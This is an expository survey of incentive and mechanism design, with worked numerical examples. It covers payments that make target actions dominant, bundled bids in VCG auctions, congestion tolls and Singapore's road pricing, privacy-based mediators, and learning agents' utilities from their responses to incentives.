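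The price is zero if no possible type gains by deviating alone, which makes the target a Nash equilibrium for every combination of types. This can happen even when the designer knows little about the utilities. In the server example, suppose each user privately values sole use of the fast server at between 5 and 7, and a shared server is still worth half as much. A user alone on the slow server gets 4 and would get at most 3.5 by joining the other user on the fast one. The original promises of 10 still make the target dominant, and the designer pays nothing. The price stays at zero as long as the fast server cannot be worth more than 8. If it could be worth 10, the user on the slow server might gain 1 by switching, and the price would be 1.

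If gains have no upper limit, the price is infinite, because whatever the payment, some type will refuse it. The designer also needs a limit on gains when the other players do not choose the target. Otherwise, no promise would be large enough to make the target action dominant for every type, even if the target were an equilibrium for all of them.

### Free promises in an auction

The first example rules out a general method, but Monderer and Tennenholtz found an important case in which different types choose different actions and the designer pays nothing. There, the existing game is a VCG auction of several goods, and the designer is an outsider who cannot change its rules.

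Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in such an auction, but each bidder must report a value for every bundle of goods, and 20 goods make more than a million bundles. *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions* (Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues, 2001) studies bidders who report their true values only for a smaller family of bundles, $\Sigma$. For any other bundle, they report the value of the most valuable bundle in $\Sigma$ that it contains. With four goods $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, $\Sigma$ might consist of $ab$, $cd$, all four goods together, and the empty bundle. A bidder then reports the true value of $ab$, the same value for $abc$, and zero for $a$ alone.

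Holzman and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium, whatever the bidders' values and however the auction breaks ties, exactly when $\Sigma$ has two properties. If a bundle is in $\Sigma$, the remaining goods must also form a bundle in $\Sigma$, and if two bundles in $\Sigma$ have no good in common, their union must be in $\Sigma$ too. When everyone else bids this way, the goods that the others do not need then always form a bundle in $\Sigma$, so a bidder who reports honestly on $\Sigma$ cannot gain by bidding differently. Bidders also have much less to communicate. If they divide 20 goods into five fixed blocks, each has to report on only 31 bundles.

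The saving can reduce the total value of the allocation. Suppose one bidder wants only $a$, worth 5 to her, and another wants only $b$, worth 6 to him. Both bid for $ab$, so only the second wins. The strategy is also not dominant. If the second bidder bids 6 for $b$ alone, the first loses by bidding only on $ab$, but could win $a$ for free by bidding on it separately.

An outsider can make the simpler bids dominant by promising a large sum to any bidder whose report has the right form, payable only if some other bidder's report does not. If every report has the right form, the outsider pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that each bidder values all the goods together at less than a known limit $\bar M$, so a promise of $2\bar M + 1$ is enough.

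The outsider can check the form of a report, such as whether the figures for $ab$ and $abc$ are equal, but not whether the figure for $ab$ is true. A bidder could therefore collect the promised sum with a false report of the right form. The scheme works only if such a lie never benefits the bidder.

This is true if the auction is frugal, which means that it never gives a bidder goods that add nothing to the value that the bidder reported. A bidder whose report has the right form then always receives a bundle in $\Sigma$. On those bundles, the recommended report gives true values, so the usual argument for honesty in a VCG auction applies. (Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, in *Beyond VCG*, use "frugality" for something else, namely how little a buyer of services overpays.)

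In an auction that is not frugal, a bidder can gain by lying. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an honest bidder receives $ab$, worth 1 to him. If he submits a certain false report, in which $c$ adds nothing, the auction breaks a tie differently and gives him $abc$, which is actually worth 1.1 to him. He pays nothing in either case, so he gains 0.1 by lying.

This case escapes the impossibility because the auction's own payments already make each type prefer its honest report to the others, so the outsider does not have to separate the types. The outsider promises the same sum for every report of the right form, so the promise does not affect a bidder's choice between two such reports. The game with Up and Down did not separate the types when the other player chose Left, and the designer's payments could not separate them either.

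### Making the deviator pay

Polevoy and Dziubiński (2022), in *Fair, Individually Rational and Cheap Adjustment*, return to a single target for all types and let the designer tax as well as pay. In one of their examples, a city wants commuters to use the subway stations nearest to their homes and jobs. It knows where they live and work, but not their tastes or how their day is going.

In the two-player scheme, a player who deviates alone from the target pays the other. No money moves if both follow the target or both deviate. On the lake, where gains are between 1 and 5, the payment could be 6. The table shows the transfers to Ana and Ben.

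| | Ben treats | Ben does not treat |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana treats** | 0, 0 | 6, −6 |
| **Ana does not treat** | −6, 6 | 0, 0 |

Ana now gets $6 - g$ if she treats and 0 if she does not, whatever Ben does. Treating is strictly better for every gain up to 5, and the same is true for Ben, so both treat and the worst-case price falls from 10 to zero.

The designer also loses nothing if it has misjudged the gains, because the transfers add up to zero in every cell. With a gain of 7, for example, Ben would not treat, and he would pay Ana 6. In the cheapest scheme for known utilities, a much smaller error about Ben's cost left the designer owing Ana 100.

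The designer needs only an upper limit on how much a player can gain by changing its own action to set the payment. Polevoy and Dziubiński also consider a designer who knows only the average of this limit across types. Such a designer can make the target strictly dominant with any probability below 1. Suppose each farmer's gain averages 3 but has no known maximum. Gains cannot be negative here, so at most one farmer in 40 can have a gain of 120 or more. A payment of 120 therefore works for both farmers at least 95% of the time. This payment is 40 times the average gain, but no money moves when it works. If someone deviates, the designer learns that the payment was too low and can raise it for the next round.

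Polevoy and Dziubiński call the scheme individually rational because a player who follows the target never has to pay. Such a player can still lose from the scheme. If treatment costs Ana 5 and clean water is worth only 2 to her, she ends with −3 when both treat, instead of 0 without the scheme. She would prefer the original game, so this scheme, like other taxes, has to be compulsory.

Polevoy and Dziubiński state that, even with two players, no procedure can ask for private values, then change only the payoffs, and still keep all the properties of their scheme. The lake example suggests why. A farmer with a gain of 5 who expects the other to treat gets 1 by treating. If misreporting that gain lowered the payment to 1, the farmer could leave the run-off untreated and get 5.

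### Known and private costs compared

A designer who can neither limit the players' gains nor estimate their average can still charge for the harm it sees. *Incentive Design in a Distributed Problem with Strategic Agents* (Ghavidel, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) compares such a rule with one for known costs. The designer in the model wants to minimise its own cost, $J$. In the lake example, $J$ might be 6 times the number of farms that do not treat their run-off.

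Under the rule for private costs, the designer works out the total harm from the players' actions and divides the bill. Let $\Theta$ be the amount by which $J$ exceeds its lowest possible value, and let $\theta_i$ be what this amount would be if only player $i$ had departed from the designer's preferred outcome. Player $i$ then pays

$$t_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\sum_j \theta_j}\,\Theta.$$

The designer needs to know only its own cost function and the players' actions. On the lake, each farmer who does not treat pays 6. If Ana's gain from not treating is 8 and Ben's is 3, Ana pays and keeps polluting, while Ben treats.

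The rule for known costs follows the VCG mechanism. Each player's payment cancels the player's own costs and makes the player bear $J$ instead, apart from a fixed amount. Both farmers then want what the designer wants, so both treat. But the rule also gives each farmer the whole benefit of treating, compared with staying out of the scheme. Ana receives 14, which is her cost of 8 plus the 6 that the designer saves. Ben receives 9 for the same action.

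Ghavidel and colleagues summarise the two rules in a table, here in slightly different words.

| Property | Known costs | Private costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose what the designer wants** | Yes | Under conditions |
| **Payments cover the excess cost** | Under conditions | Yes |
| **Nobody prefers to stay out** | Yes | Under conditions |
| **Equal harm means equal payment, and more harm never means a lower one** | Under conditions | Yes |

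A designer who knows the costs can use either rule in the table, and so never loses a property by knowing them. Private costs seem to have some advantages here because the table compares two particular rules. The first "yes" requires $J$ to be strictly convex, so that the designer has a single best outcome.

The entry on staying out is weaker for private costs than it looks, because Ghavidel and colleagues prove it for players who ignore the charge when they choose their actions and who, if they refuse to join, must still pay for the harm they would do alone. If Ana could stay out for free, she would keep her gain of 8 and avoid paying the 6.

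## Tolls and recommendations in games with many players, from 2002

Charging each player separately for the harm it causes is practical only if the designer can watch every player. A city usually cannot watch each of its thousands of drivers, but it can count the cars on each road and charge every driver on that road the same toll.

### Two roads and one toll

Pigou used two roads between the same two towns to explain the problem. Suppose 6,000 drivers make the trip every morning. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, so it is quicker unless everyone uses it. Drivers keep switching to it until all 6,000 use it and each trip takes 60 minutes. If half of them took the wide road, the other half would need only 30 minutes, and nobody's trip would take longer.

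When $n$ drivers use the narrow road, one more driver adds 0.01 minutes to each of their trips, or $n/100$ minutes in total. The drivers' total travel time is lowest at $n = 3{,}000$, where an extra driver on the narrow road would spend 30 minutes there and add a total of 30 minutes to the others' trips. The sum is 60 minutes, the same as the trip on the wide road.

If a minute is worth 0.1 to every driver, the right toll for the narrow road is 3, the value of the 30 minutes of total delay that each driver causes the others. With 3,000 drivers on the narrow road, each of them loses 3 in time and pays 3 in toll. A driver on the wide road loses 6 in time, so nobody gains by switching.

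The toll reduces total travel time from 360,000 to 270,000 minutes, a saving worth 9,000. But every driver still bears a cost of 6. The city collects the whole 9,000 as toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if it returns the money or spends it on something they value.

To calculate this toll, the city has to know how delays grow with traffic and what a minute is worth. If traffic also slowed the wide road, the city would need to know the number of drivers too.

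### When some drivers are in more of a hurry

Suppose that a minute is worth 0.3 to each of 1,000 drivers and 0.06 to each of the other 5,000. The average is still 0.1, but with the toll of 3, only the 1,000 hurried drivers take the narrow road, and the trip then lasts 10 minutes. Each of the other drivers would save 50 minutes by joining them, which is worth exactly the toll, so none of them gains by switching.

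| Toll | Drivers on narrow road | Total minutes | Value of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6,000 | 360,000 | 36,000 |
| **1.8** | 3,000 | 270,000 | 23,400 |
| **3** | 1,000 | 310,000 | 21,000 |

A toll of 1.8 leads to the fewest minutes of travel, because the less hurried drivers value a 30-minute saving at 1.8 and 2,000 of them join the narrow road. The toll of 3 leads to the lowest cost in money, because it keeps the narrow road fast for drivers who value time five times as much. One toll achieved both aims when everyone valued time equally, but now the city has to choose between the two aims.

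Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, proved that tolls can minimize total travel time for very general mixtures of values of time if all drivers share a starting point and a destination. The tolls depend on the mixture, however. To calculate the toll of 1.8, the city must know that the 3,000th driver, counting from the most hurried, values a minute at 0.06, but it doesn't need to know who that driver is.

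Brown and Marden (2017), in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, studied a planner who doesn't know the distribution of values of time, only that they lie between $v_L$ and $v_H$. The planner can charge for delay as if every minute were worth $\sqrt{v_L v_H}$. In the example this is about 0.134, so the toll is $0.134 \times n/100$, which rises with traffic. About 1,850 drivers use the narrow road if they all value a minute at 0.06, and about 4,150 do if they all value it at 0.3. In both cases drivers spend about 283,000 minutes in total, 5% more than the minimum, and no mixture of values within the range gives a higher total.

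With $q = v_L/v_H$, the largest possible ratio of total delay to the minimum on these two roads is

$$\frac{4}{3}\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt q}{(1+\sqrt q)^2}\right).$$

Brown and Marden derived this bound for parallel roads whose delays rise linearly with traffic. If the planner knows the value of time exactly, the ratio is 1. As the range widens, the ratio approaches 4/3, which is no better than having no toll.

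They later showed that a planner can do better with very steep tolls. The city could charge nothing when up to 3,000 drivers use the narrow road, and raise everyone's toll by 0.06 for each driver beyond that. About 3,030 drivers would then use it if they all valued a minute at 0.06, and about 3,140 if they all valued it at 0.3. The toll acts almost like a limit on the number of cars, so the value drivers place on their time hardly affects how many use the road. But if the city miscounts by 50 cars, the toll is wrong by 3.

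### Prices that follow the traffic

*Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (Sandholm, 2002) studies a planner who does not know how much each trip is worth to the driver and cannot observe which route each driver takes. If the planner could observe routes, it could use the VCG mechanism to assign one to each driver. But a driver sent on a detour may take the short road anyway, and a planner who sees only total traffic cannot punish that driver.

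Tolls cannot always make the right choice dominant either. If all drivers are alike, a route that is dominant for one is dominant for all, so they cannot spread out over several roads. Sandholm therefore required only that drivers who keep adjusting to current conditions eventually reach the best outcome.

His solution is to charge for the delay that a driver causes at the current level of traffic. If $u$ drivers use a street and each bears a delay cost of $c(u)$, the toll is

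$$p(u) = u\,c'(u).$$

Suppose a single road into town again takes one minute per 100 drivers, and a minute is worth 0.1 to everyone. Each driver then pays a toll of 0.001 times the number of cars on the road. The trip is worth between 0 and 12 to each of 6,000 people, with values spread evenly over this range. The toll reduces the number of drivers from 4,000 to 3,000, each of whom loses 3 in time and pays 3. This is the best number because the trip is worth 6 to the last driver, which equals the 3 that driver loses in time plus the 3 in delay to others.

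If the trips are instead worth between 0 and 24, the same rule leads to 4,000 drivers and a toll of 4, which is again best. The city does not need to know which case it is in. A fixed toll of 3, calculated for the first case, would lead to 4,200 drivers in the second.

Under Sandholm's prices, a driver's gain from changing route equals the resulting change in everyone's total utility, not counting tolls. This makes the total a potential function for the game, so drivers raise it whenever they switch to a route that is better for them, even if they don't know it exists.

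Sandholm's two main assumptions about how drivers adjust are that choices with higher payoffs gain users on average, and that behaviour keeps changing as long as somebody could gain by switching. Drivers do not have to predict what others will do. The sum of delay and toll must also rise with traffic, which requires $u\,c''(u) > -2c'(u)$. This holds whenever delays grow at a constant or increasing rate.

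Once traffic has settled, the city can freeze the tolls, and drivers will return to the same pattern after a disturbance. If the number of drivers is fixed, the city can also lower the tolls and subsidise the streets least sensitive to congestion, so that it collects no money overall. But Sandholm assumes a patient planner who cares only about where traffic ends up, not about the weeks or months of bad traffic before that.

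### What the planner still has to know

Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extended the method to other kinds of harm, including pollution and congestion on computer networks. Each player's utility from action $i$ is $F_i(x) + \theta_i$, where $x$ describes how many people choose each action. The planner knows the common part, $F_i$, but not the personal part, $\theta_i$. The price of action $i$ is the harm that one more person choosing it would do to everyone else:

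$$P_i(x) = -\sum_j x_j \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This version also lets drivers choose when to leave. Early and late drivers delay each other unequally, so without tolls, traffic is not guaranteed to settle. The tolls give the game a potential function, which ensures that traffic settles.

The method is certain to work if the total of the common payoffs, $\sum_i x_i F_i(x)$, is concave. Roughly, this means that crowding does more and more damage as it increases. The method can fail when people benefit from each other's choices. For example, suppose a bus runs more often the more people use it. Each of $n$ riders gains $n/100$ from the service and loses 8 to fares and inconvenience. If all 1,000 residents rode, each would be 2 better off than by staying home. An extra rider benefits the others by a total of $n/100$, so the rule pays each rider a subsidy of that amount, which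 raises the rider's payoff to $2n/100 - 8$. If fewer than 400 people ride, this payoff is negative, and riders give up one after another until the bus is empty.

Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, added chance to how people adjust their choices. Random choices could occasionally push the number of riders above 400, and the subsidy would then attract the rest, but in a large town this might take a very long time.

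The condition that $\theta_i$ is added to the common payoff is also restrictive. It allows people to differ in how much they value a trip or dislike a particular road, but not in how much they value time, because a driver's value of time multiplies the delay. For the same reason, the planner with hurried and unhurried drivers could not calculate the harm in money from a count of cars alone.

The VCG mechanism requires neither concavity nor this simple form, and Sandholm shows that in equilibrium its payments are the same as his tolls. But it has to collect a report from every driver, compute an assignment and make people follow it. Tolls require none of this because drivers choose their own routes, and the tolls adjust when the population changes.

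### Finding tolls by trial

So far the planner has known how traffic affects travel times. Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014) drop this assumption in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*. Their planner knows the road map, the number of drivers making each trip, and the traffic it wants on every road. It can set tolls, see the resulting equilibrium, and try again.

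With two roads, the city can easily find the right toll by trial and error. Suppose the narrow road passes a school and the city wants only 2,000 cars there. In the original example, where every minute is worth 0.1, a toll of 3 brings 3,000 cars and a toll of 5 brings 1,000, so the city tries 4 and reaches its target. In a larger network, a toll on one road sends traffic onto others, so the city cannot adjust each toll separately.

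Bhaskar and colleagues treat the unknown delays and the correct tolls as the coordinates of a single point. Their algorithm starts with a region that must contain this point and repeats the following steps.

1. It takes the centre of the region as a guess about both the delays and the tolls.
2. The planner imposes the guessed tolls and observes the traffic. If this matches the target, the search is over.
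3. If the guessed delays and tolls would not have produced the target even in theory, some drivers in the target pattern would prefer another route under the guess. Under the true delays and the correct tolls, they would not.
4. If the guess does predict the target but the real traffic is different, some drivers are using a route that the guess makes more costly than another. The true delays must make it no more costly.
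5. Step 3 or 4 gives an inequality that the true point satisfies and the guess violates. The algorithm discards the part of the region on the wrong side and draws a smaller region around the rest.

The ellipsoid method is a standard technique for solving systems of inequalities. If delays rise linearly with traffic, it finds tolls that produce the target exactly, and the number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If delays follow convex polynomials, it comes as close to the target as the planner likes. The planner can also rule out tolls on certain roads or limit the total any driver pays.

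The algorithm only has to learn enough about the delays to find the tolls. It may never learn the true delay functions, because different ones can produce the same traffic under every toll. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the number of trials must still grow at least in proportion to the number of roads, even if the roads are parallel and their delays are linear. A city with 1,000 roads could need a very large number of trials and would have to wait for traffic to settle after each one. A simulation would be quicker, but it would have to respond to tolls as real drivers do.

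The method also takes the target as given. Without knowing the delays, the city can decide to protect a school, but it can't work out which traffic pattern has the lowest total travel time. The model adds each toll to the delay in the same way for every driver, so it leaves out differences in how much drivers value their time.

### Singapore's road charges

Singapore has used a simple form of trial and error for decades. As Sandholm recounts, it introduced the first congestion charge in 1975, which required drivers to have a window sticker to enter the city centre at peak times. In 1998 it replaced the stickers with gantries that deduct the charge electronically.

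Under the electronic system, Singapore's Land Transport Authority has aimed for speeds of 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h on other main roads. It measures speeds and reviews the charges every few months, and can raise a charge where traffic is slower than the target range or lower it where traffic is faster. Charges vary by place and time of day but stay fixed between reviews, so drivers know them in advance.

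The authority can restore the target speed without knowing anyone's utility function, as long as enough drivers respond to price. If a one-dollar toll increase isn't enough, the authority can add another dollar at the next review.

But an authority can reach its target speed even if the target is wrong. Suppose it wants the trip on the single road into town to take 30 minutes, which means 3,000 cars. If trips are worth between 0 and 12, the necessary charge is 3, and 3,000 is the best number of cars. If they are worth between 0 and 24, the necessary charge is 9 and the authority measures the same speed, but 1,000 people stay at home even though their trips are worth more than all the delay they would cause.

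If a minute is worth 0.1, a charge of 9 is three times the harm that an extra driver does, so the target looks too strict. But if a minute is worth 0.3, the charge equals the harm and the target is right. The authority cannot tell which case it faces from the speeds and charges alone, so it needs more information about drivers' preferences.

### One public number for all players

Smith, Dong and Yang (2025), in *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information*, use similar feedback for supply chains and for software agents that bid for computing capacity. In the bidding model, the designer publishes a number $z$, which each agent pays for every unit it requests. If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s request and $C$ the total capacity, the designer updates the price by

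$$z_{t+1} = \max\Big\{0,\; z_t + \eta\Big(\sum_i p_{i,t} - C\Big)\Big\}.$$

The price rises when the agents request too much and falls when they request too little. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the price changes and must be small enough to prevent growing swings. If the process settles, the requests fit within the capacity, and the price is zero unless they use all of it. The agents don't have to tell the designer or each other anything about their utilities.

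Smith and colleagues claim more than this. They call their method utility shaping: the designer adds prices or penalties to the players' payoffs so that selfish choices lead to the social optimum. For players with private types, they state that there is a unique equilibrium under four assumptions:

- The set of possible actions is convex and bounded, and includes its boundary.
- Each player's utility is concave in its own action.
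- Total welfare is strongly concave, so it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.
- The slopes of the players' expected utilities change at a limited rate.

They also assume a particular S-shaped relation between effort and reliability. For a radio, effort could be the signal strength and reliability the share of messages that arrive. They argue that this shape, combined with convex costs, provides the necessary curvature.

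The proof that the equilibrium is socially optimal has a gap. It assumes that when one player changes its action, total welfare changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff, which is false if the action affects others. For example, a radio that transmits with more power may raise its own payoff by 1 but lower a neighbour's by 2 through interference, so total welfare falls. The proof leaves out the neighbour's loss, which a toll should charge for. A common price for capacity can still limit the total amount requested, but interference would need a separate charge.

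The simulations support the claim about capacity better than the claim about the optimum. In a supply chain with 50 firms, utility shaping ended with no capacity violations. With prices alone, violations continued in about half of the final rounds according to the paper's table, and in all of them according to its text. For one setting of the reliability curve, the median welfare gap to a central planner is 6.01 with shaping and 7.98 with prices alone in the table, but 6.16 and 9.43 in the text. None of the decentralised methods came within the chosen tolerance of 0.001 in 500 rounds.

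### Mediators who recommend actions

Sandholm's tolls lead drivers to a good outcome gradually. A navigation app could instead ask drivers where they are going and recommend a route to each before they leave. Such a mediator may also help when players don't know each other's types and cannot tell which of several equilibria to expect.

The mediator could calculate an equilibrium for the reported types and tell each player their part in it. If everyone has reported honestly, nobody gains by ignoring the advice. But a player may gain by misreporting their type, because the mediator may then choose a different equilibrium for everybody.

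*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with people who choose between the beach and the mountains. Everyone likes company, and anyone who goes alone gets 0. If everyone goes to the beach, beach lovers get 10 and mountain lovers 5. If everyone goes to the mountains, these payoffs are reversed. Both outcomes are equilibria. Suppose the mediator sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority, and to the mountains otherwise. With 501 mountain lovers and 500 beach lovers, everyone is sent to the beach. If one mountain lover withholds her report, the mediator sees a tie and recommends the mountains, so she gets 10 instead of 5. Her report changes where a thousand other people go, even though her own trip hardly affects them.

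### Privacy as a reason for honesty

Kearns and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much any one report can influence the advice to others. They use differential privacy, a standard from computer science for protecting personal data. Let $M(t)$ be the mediator's randomly chosen recommendations when the players report types $t$. The mediator is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every player $i$, all reports $t_i$ and $t_i'$, all reports $t_{-i}$ by the others, and every set $S$ of possible results,

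$$\Pr[M(t_i, t_{-i}) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(t_i', t_{-i}) \in S] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, changing one report barely changes the probability of any result, so someone who sees the result learns little about that report.

This standard is too strict for a mediator, because a driver's recommended route has to depend on where she is going. Kearns and colleagues introduce joint differential privacy, which applies the inequality only to the other players' recommendations. Ana's report can determine her own route but can have only a small effect on the routes recommended to everyone else.

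To see why this limits the gain from manipulation, suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the mediator's advice is an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than $\alpha$ by departing from it. A player who withholds her report and chooses her own action can gain in two ways. Her action may be better than the recommended one, which adds at most $\alpha$. The others may also receive different advice, but privacy limits the effect of this on her expected utility to $\varepsilon + \delta$. Her total gain is therefore at most

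$$\eta = \alpha + \varepsilon + \delta.$$

This holds whatever the players believe about each other's types, so the mediator needs no common prior.

To achieve privacy, the mediator simulates no-regret learners and adds random noise to the payoffs they learn from. More noise makes $\varepsilon$ smaller but $\alpha$ larger. If one player's action can change another's utility by at most $\gamma$, and each player has $k$ actions, the faster of two algorithms has an error $\alpha$ of about $\gamma k^{3/2}\sqrt n/\varepsilon$, leaving out constants and logarithms. The best compromise makes $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ about equal, which gives

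$$\eta \approx \sqrt{\gamma}\; n^{1/4} k^{3/4}.$$

In a game with $n$ players where each player's influence is $\gamma = 1/n$, the possible gain is about $k^{3/4}/n^{1/4}$. It approaches zero slowly as the game grows, and halving it takes 16 times as many players. With a million players and ten actions each, the possible gain is about 0.18 of the whole range of utility. A second algorithm depends much less on the number of actions but can take exponentially long to run.

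In this model, players may refuse to report or ignore the advice, but they cannot report a false type. Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, remove this restriction for games such as traffic, in which costs depend on how many people use each resource. Kearns and colleagues' mediator recommends a correlated equilibrium, in which a player's advice may carry information about what others will do, so a false report might bring more useful advice. Rogers and Roth's mediator calculates an approximate Nash equilibrium that gives every driver a definite route. A driver can hardly change the others' routes, so she does best to choose the best reply to them. Reporting honestly and following the advice gives her that reply, apart from a small error.

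Their mediator lets simulated drivers switch to better routes one at a time, using noisy counts of the traffic on each road. It also limits how often each driver may switch, so that no single report has much influence. The amount a driver can gain by lying again tends to zero as the number of players grows. The mediator does not need to be able to check reports, make payments or enforce its advice, but it needs information about how traffic affects delays.

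Rogers and Roth note that when delays are linear and drivers know each other's types, total delay at an equilibrium of a routing game can be up to 2.5 times the minimum. If drivers don't know each other's types, and the types are correlated, the ratio has no upper limit. A mediator that recommends an equilibrium of the game with known types can therefore prevent the worst cases, but total delay can still be well above the minimum.

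*Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (2015) adds tolls to reduce that congestion. The right tolls depend on where people want to go, so a driver might name a false destination to make her own route cheaper. The paper's mediator again uses differential privacy, here to limit each report's influence on the tolls as well as the recommended routes. Drivers may opt out of the mediator, lie to it or ignore its advice, and everyone on a road pays the same toll. Sandholm's tolls adjust to the traffic and so need no reports, but they take time to work, whereas the mediator can announce tolls and routes before anyone sets out. Drivers report only their starting point and destination, and the model adds the toll to each driver's delay as if all drivers valued a minute equally.

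## Inferring utilities from responses to incentives, 2008 to 2026

A city can find a working toll by trial and error and still know little about its drivers. But every reaction to a price limits what a person's utility function can be. A designer who keeps track of these limits can predict reactions to untried prices.

### What one choice reveals

The inequality that showed which payments would make a type choose one action over another also works in reverse. If a player chooses action $a$ when the designer pays $v(a)$ for it and $v(b)$ for some alternative $b$, the player's unknown utility $u$ must satisfy

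$$u(b) - u(a) \;\le\; v(a) - v(b).$$

The designer knows the right side of the inequality because it set the payments. The choice therefore puts an upper limit on a difference in utility that the designer cannot see. Different payments would have tested a different limit.

Suppose Ana gains 2.3 from not treating her run-off, but the designer knows only that her gain is between 1 and 5. Each season, the designer offers her a payment in the middle of the range that is still possible.

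| Season | Offer | Ana's choice | Gains still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | treats | 1 to 3 |
| **2** | 2 | does not treat | 2 to 3 |
| **3** | 2.5 | treats | 2 to 2.5 |
| **4** | 2.25 | does not treat | 2.25 to 2.5 |

Each offer halves the range, so after nine offers it is less than 0.01 wide. The information rent shrinks with it.

Learning has a price, however, because Ana leaves her run-off untreated whenever the offer is too low. Suppose the designer values treatment at 6. After the fourth season, it can offer 2.5 and be sure that she accepts, which nets 3.5 per season. An offer of 2.375 would save 0.125 in every later season if she accepted, but would lose a whole season's 3.5 if she refused. If all gains from 2.25 to 2.5 are equally likely, the lower offer is worth trying only if more than 28 seasons remain. (Ana could also refuse a good offer to get a better one later,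 but here she takes each offer at face value.)

### Watching without intervening

An outsider can also derive inequalities from behaviour it did not influence. Economists have long inferred consumers' preferences from their purchases in this way, a method called revealed preference. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, describe inverse game theory as an extension of this idea to several players. The aim is to find utility functions that would make the observed play an equilibrium.

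Far too many utilities usually fit the observed behaviour. If neither farmer on the lake ever treats, an observer learns only that neither farmer's gain from not treating is negative. Ana's gain could be 0.1 or 100, and another ten years of the same behaviour would not narrow the range.

In the slightly richer case of two users with a fast and a slow server, suppose user 1 always takes the fast server and user 2 the slow one, and the observer knows that sharing a server halves its value. User 2 must then value the fast server at no more than twice the slow one, since otherwise user 2 would rather share the fast server. But the observer cannot tell whether the slow server is worth 4 or 4,000 to user 2, because multiplying all of a user's utilities by a thousand changes none of the user's choices.

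An offer of money fixes the scale of the inferred utilities. If user 2 moves to the fast server for a payment of 1, the loss from sharing is at most 1. Vasileiou and co-authors draw the same contrast between learning from fixed data and designing informative experiments.

### Teaching a policy

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, used such experiments on a single agent who makes a sequence of decisions. The agent's actions affect which state it enters next. Each state $s$ gives the agent a reward $R(s)$, and a reward one step later is worth only a fraction $\gamma$ as much. The agent follows the policy (a rule for what to do in each state) that gives it the highest total reward. The designer wants the agent to adopt a particular policy. It sees the agent's policy and knows everything about the setting except $R$. It can attach a payment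 $\Delta(s) \ge 0$ to each state, up to a limit on the expected total payment.

Their companion paper has the example of a child who stops at the park on his way home from school. In a small version, the child gets $p$ for every period in the park and $h$ once when he reaches home, which is one step away. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.7$, staying in the park for good is worth $p + 0.7p + 0.49p + \dots$, or about $3.33p$, and leaving is worth $h$. If he stays, his parents can infer that $h \le 3.33p$. They then promise him 2 for coming home. If he comes, they learn that $h + 2 \ge 3.33p$. The pairs $(p, h)$ that satisfy both inequalities are the rewards consistent with his behaviour.

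For larger problems, Zhang and Parkes use a result by Ng and Russell (2000) from inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers rewards from an agent's behaviour. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for the rewards $R$ if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the total value of starting in each state. The inequality means that following the policy leads to a future at least as valuable as taking $a$ instead. When the designer adds payments $\Delta$, $R + \Delta$ replaces $R$.

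Inverse reinforcement learning mostly observed behavior without trying to change it. Researchers who wanted a machine to imitate a human expert could accept almost any reward function consistent with what the expert did. Zhang and Parkes need a reward function with the right scale as well as the right shape, because an incentive that is too small, such as a five-dollar discount on a car, will not change what anybody does.

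1. The designer lists the inequalities that follow from the agent's present policy.
2. It picks a reward function that satisfies them as its guess, together with affordable payments that would make an agent with those rewards strictly prefer the target policy.
3. It offers these payments. If the agent adopts the target policy, the search is over.
4. If the agent does anything else, the guess was wrong. The designer adds the inequalities from the new behaviour, which rule out the guess and others near it, and returns to step 2.

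If no guess is left, no affordable payments can produce the target policy by the required margin.

### How many rounds it takes

The number of rounds depends on the choice of guess. With Ana, the designer always tried the middle of the range. For many unknown rewards at once, the counterpart of the middle is the centroid, the balance point of the region that is still possible. Any flat cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. Every failed offer therefore removes at least that share of the possible rewards. Zhang and Parkes show that the number of rounds is at most

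$$|S| \log_b \frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1 - 1/e} \approx 1.58, \qquad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $\varepsilon$ the margin by which the agent must prefer the target policy.

With 100 states, $R_{\max} = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, this is about 1,640 rounds, which is few compared with the number of possible reward functions but more than most agents would tolerate. The centroid is hard to compute, so Zhang and Parkes also tried a simpler rule, which picks the guess and the payments that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. In simulations of an advertiser who wanted a website to arrange its links in a certain way, this rule needed about 10 rounds on average with up to 100 states. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes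 and Chen, 2009) developed this version of the problem further and gave conditions for a logarithmic number of rounds.

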